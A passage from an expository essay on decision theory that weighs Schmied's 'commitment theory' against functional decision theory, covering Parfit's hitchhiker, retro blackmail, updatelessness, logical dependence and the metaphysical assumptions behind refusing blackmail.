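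The criterion does help to describe what an agent gains by discovering a dependence. Her probabilities for the output of a strangely written program needn't follow her wishes until she proves that the program is equivalent to her own, and then they do. In Herrmann's sense, ambient control begins with that discovery, although the two outputs would have matched without it.

### Commitment without a new kind of control

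A causal decision theorist can accept many of FDT's verdicts by appealing to the value of commitment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit yourself now to refusing blackmail, provided that the commitment works and predictors can foresee it. Schmied proposes covering all such cases with one "great commitment", a resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. When the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has brought you to the city, you pay because you have become someone who acts this way, even though paying does you no good. Schmied reserves the word "rational" for decision theory and calls the study of these commitments "commitment theory".

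MacAskill had drawn a similar distinction, using chess as an example. Checkmate is the standard of success, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never made clear whether FDT is a standard for acts, agents or ways of deciding. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has also written on FDT, told Schmied that CDT and FDT could both be right, because CDT is about which act is rational and FDT is about which decision algorithm is rational. Schmied disagreed, because FDT's proponents say the act itself is correct.

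The commitment reading accounts well for updatelessness, but not for logical dependence. If a causal decision theorist commits to cooperating before somebody copies her, she causes both copies to cooperate. If she commits after the copying, the commitment binds only her, and she has no causal reason to make it. Schmied says commitment theory still needs the right counterfactuals for dealing with agents similar to oneself, and treats this as a separate question. So commitment theory can't give all of FDT's verdicts by itself.

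Yudkowsky raised the related objection that a CDT agent, even after committing itself, remains vulnerable to anyone who predicted it from an earlier version, as in retro blackmail. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted humans in enough detail for this to matter. That seems right about people, but the reply is weaker for a program whose old code is on someone else's computer.

Other readers doubted that they could keep such a commitment. One reader would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self, but if it came to burning to death, "my past self is on his own". Schmied thinks it is an empirical question what people can bring themselves to do. It is also unclear which past self to consult. Carlsmith had the same worry about updateless versions of EDT, because different earlier states of knowledge can favour different policies.

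Commitment gives no help to an agent who never had the chance to commit. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, which he labels a rant, Schmied imagines an AI system that somebody creates and immediately blackmails. Good results for agents who refuse don't give this one a reason to refuse now. Schmied thinks that anyone who still wants it to refuse has to say something about what exists, and he finds three ways of doing so:

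- There are other branches of reality, and by refusing, the agent prevents the blackmail there.
- There is one reality, and by refusing, the agent makes it the case that the blackmail never happened.
- The agent may be an abstract computation, whose output determines whether anyone gets blackmailed in the physical world.

Schmied is sympathetic to claims of this kind but objects that the published case for FDT leaves them out. *Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* (2014) had already argued that no decision theory can give a verdict without assumptions about the situation it is applied to, including what is free to vary. An FDT supporter might try to avoid the three claims by saying that the agent could be the predictor's model of her. Schmied answers that a crude predictor's model has no experiences, so an agent who reasoned this way would have to doubt whether she is having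 the experiences she seems to have.

Wei Dai commented that he had been open about such assumptions from the start. His first post on UDT suggested treating all mathematical structures as if they might exist, or as things an agent might care about directly. If every possible world exists, it makes sense for an agent to keep caring about the ones her observations exclude. But Dai added that this reasoning doesn't extend to mathematics, because an agent who has worked out that a digit of pi is even would have to keep caring about an impossible world where it is odd, and it seems to make no sense to say that such worlds exist too.
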